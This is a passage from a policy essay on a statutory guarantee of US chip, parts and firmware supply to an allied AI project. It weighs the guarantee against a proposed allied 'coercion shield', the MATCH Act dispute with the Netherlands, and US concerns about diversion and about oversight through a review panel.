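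In principle, an act needs only a majority in each house, though ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. A treaty needs two thirds of the senators voting and would be taken more seriously abroad, but a later statute would override it, as the 1978 act overrode the Tarapur fuel agreement. The members could reasonably ask for both.

### The package against three shocks

| Shock | Without a guarantee | With the whole package |
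|---|---|---|
| A letter like that of June 2026 | New chips, parts and updates can stop the same day | New chips can pause for up to 30 days; parts and updates continue |
| A rule like that of November 2026 | Sites may suddenly need licenses, and installed chips may come under new limits | The project is exempt, apart from restrictions it accepted at signing |
| A new statute | Everything can stop on the date Congress chooses | Everything can still stop, but the project keeps its delivered chips, its firmware key and a claim for damages |

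If Nvidia received a letter, it would probably stop shipments before its lawyers had checked the guarantee. The act should therefore protect a supplier, until the dispute is settled, from any penalty for shipments that the guarantee authorizes. The letter would then be little more than a request for a pause. The US government took about two and a half weeks to restore foreigners' access to Fable 5, so 30 days would have been enough to resolve a problem of that kind.

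The guarantee would protect the project best against a new rule, because an agency's regulation cannot override a statute. If BIS added Canada to the list of countries where advanced chips require a license, the project's Canadian site would already have one. The project would not need the same protection from the November rule's limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies. It has no need for such customers, so it could accept those limits from the start, in return for a promise that the list of forbidden customers would not grow without its members' consent.

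If Congress passed a new statute overriding the guarantee, the guarantee would mostly give the project time and money. Congress has passed such laws when it was angry enough. In December 2019, it barred the transfer of F-35s to Turkey unless Turkey gave up its Russian missiles, so even a sympathetic president could not easily have reversed Turkey's expulsion from the F-35 program. After such a law, the project would have to rely on the chips it already had and its right to repair them.

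The requirement to mention the project explicitly would still be useful. Leicht describes allied users of Fable as "collateral damage of domestic U.S. policy", cut off by officials who had not thought about them. A guarantee is well suited to preventing that kind of harm, because U.S. officials would have to decide openly to break a promise to allies.

### Leicht's threat to withhold machines and memory

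Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" instead of relying on promises. If the United States stopped selling chips to the coalition, its members would stop supplying the lithography machines and raw materials that American AI depends on, and memory too if South Korea joined. The threat is aimed partly at Nvidia, which cannot make chips without these inputs. Leicht hopes Nvidia would lobby Washington to let the sales continue. He considers the demand modest because the US government would only have to leave an existing trade alone.

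China has shown that such pressure can work. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. Within weeks it agreed on a truce with the United States, in which China suspended those controls and the United States suspended its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies. Unlike China, however, most members of Leicht's coalition depend on American troops for their defense.

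Leicht himself calls the shield "a highly risky bet" because it would use up the coalition's best bargaining power on a single purpose. He also doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join. Without South Korea, the coalition would have no large memory maker, and the threat would depend mainly on ASML.

A Dutch embargo would be awkward to use as leverage. A ban on new lithography machines would take effect too slowly, and refusing to service existing ones would also stop TSMC from making the chips that the coalition wants to buy. ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources for its most advanced machines, so the US government could respond to an embargo by cutting off that supply.

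A smaller version of this dispute was already under way in late 2026. The proposed MATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to extend US controls to the chipmaking equipment of allies that missed a 150-day deadline to align their controls with those of the US, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". His government also argues that the bill would hurt European industry, according to Stan's *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026).

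Major EU countries and the European Commission backed the Dutch, and Brussels was preparing for possible retaliation (The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026)). Since 2023 the EU has had a law for such cases, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows export restrictions and other measures. But the Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case before the member states vote, which is far too slow to respond to a letter sent on a Friday evening.

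The same bill could burden South Korean companies' plants in China but would also slow their Chinese competitors, according to 고 (2026) in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*. A coalition that needed Seoul to stop memory exports would have to overcome mixed interests like these each time.

The threat of retaliation would be more useful as a clause in the guarantee than as a substitute for it. The United States would promise chips, parts and updates, while the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would promise to keep supplying machines and memory. If one side stopped supplying the other, the other could suspend an equivalent amount of its own supplies after a fixed notice period. International law already lets a country suspend a treaty that another party has seriously broken. Setting the terms in advance would make the threat more believable and retaliation less likely to escalate. The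 United States would also get a commitment from its own suppliers, which it does not have now.

### The supplier's objection

American officials would object that an irrevocable license removes a safeguard they may need. A member that is friendly today could elect leaders who share the project's computing power with China. Employees could resell chips. The project might also build a dangerous model, and stopping the supply of chips would be one of the few peaceful ways to slow the project down.

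Even the closest allies have had lapses in export control. For decades Canada could import many American military goods without a license. In April 1999 the US State Department sharply narrowed this exemption because controlled goods had gone from Canada to prohibited countries. It restored much of the exemption in 2001, after Canada had passed stricter laws and begun to register and inspect the companies that handled such goods. The United States was right to narrow the exemption, and an unconditional guarantee would have removed the pressure that led Canada to tighten its controls.

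The United States could still revoke the license under this package. It could pause deliveries of new chips by itself for 30 days. After that, a panel of three people with security clearances could decide whether the evidence met one of the stated grounds. The United States would choose one panelist, the other members would choose another, and both sides would agree on the chair in advance. A member accused of diversion would have no part in choosing the panel. Canada's exemption would probably have failed such a test in 1999, and the panel could have set the same conditions for restoring it.

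Officials might still refuse to show their best evidence to a foreign panelist if it came from a spy or an intercepted call. The panel could let the American member describe such evidence without revealing its source, but the other panelists would have to take much of it on trust. In a project with a few large sites, inspectors could often settle the matter by counting the chips.

The panel would be less suited to judging whether a model was dangerous, because experts disagree about that and the members will have designed their own safety rules. If the United States belongs to the project, it can argue its case and vote on what the project trains. Otherwise, it would be promising to supply a competitor whose models it could not inspect or stop.

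Chatham House calls recent American policy on chip exports "inconsistent and mercurial" and argues that allies need a stable position. Washington could gain from offering one, since a customer with a firm guarantee has less reason to buy European or Chinese alternatives. This argument about Washington's interest is persuasive for a project like Forethought's, in which the United States would be the largest shareholder and lose the most from an interruption. It is much weaker for Leicht's coalition, which aims to stop depending on American AI. Washington would probably refuse to sign a guarantee for that coalition, however carefully worded.
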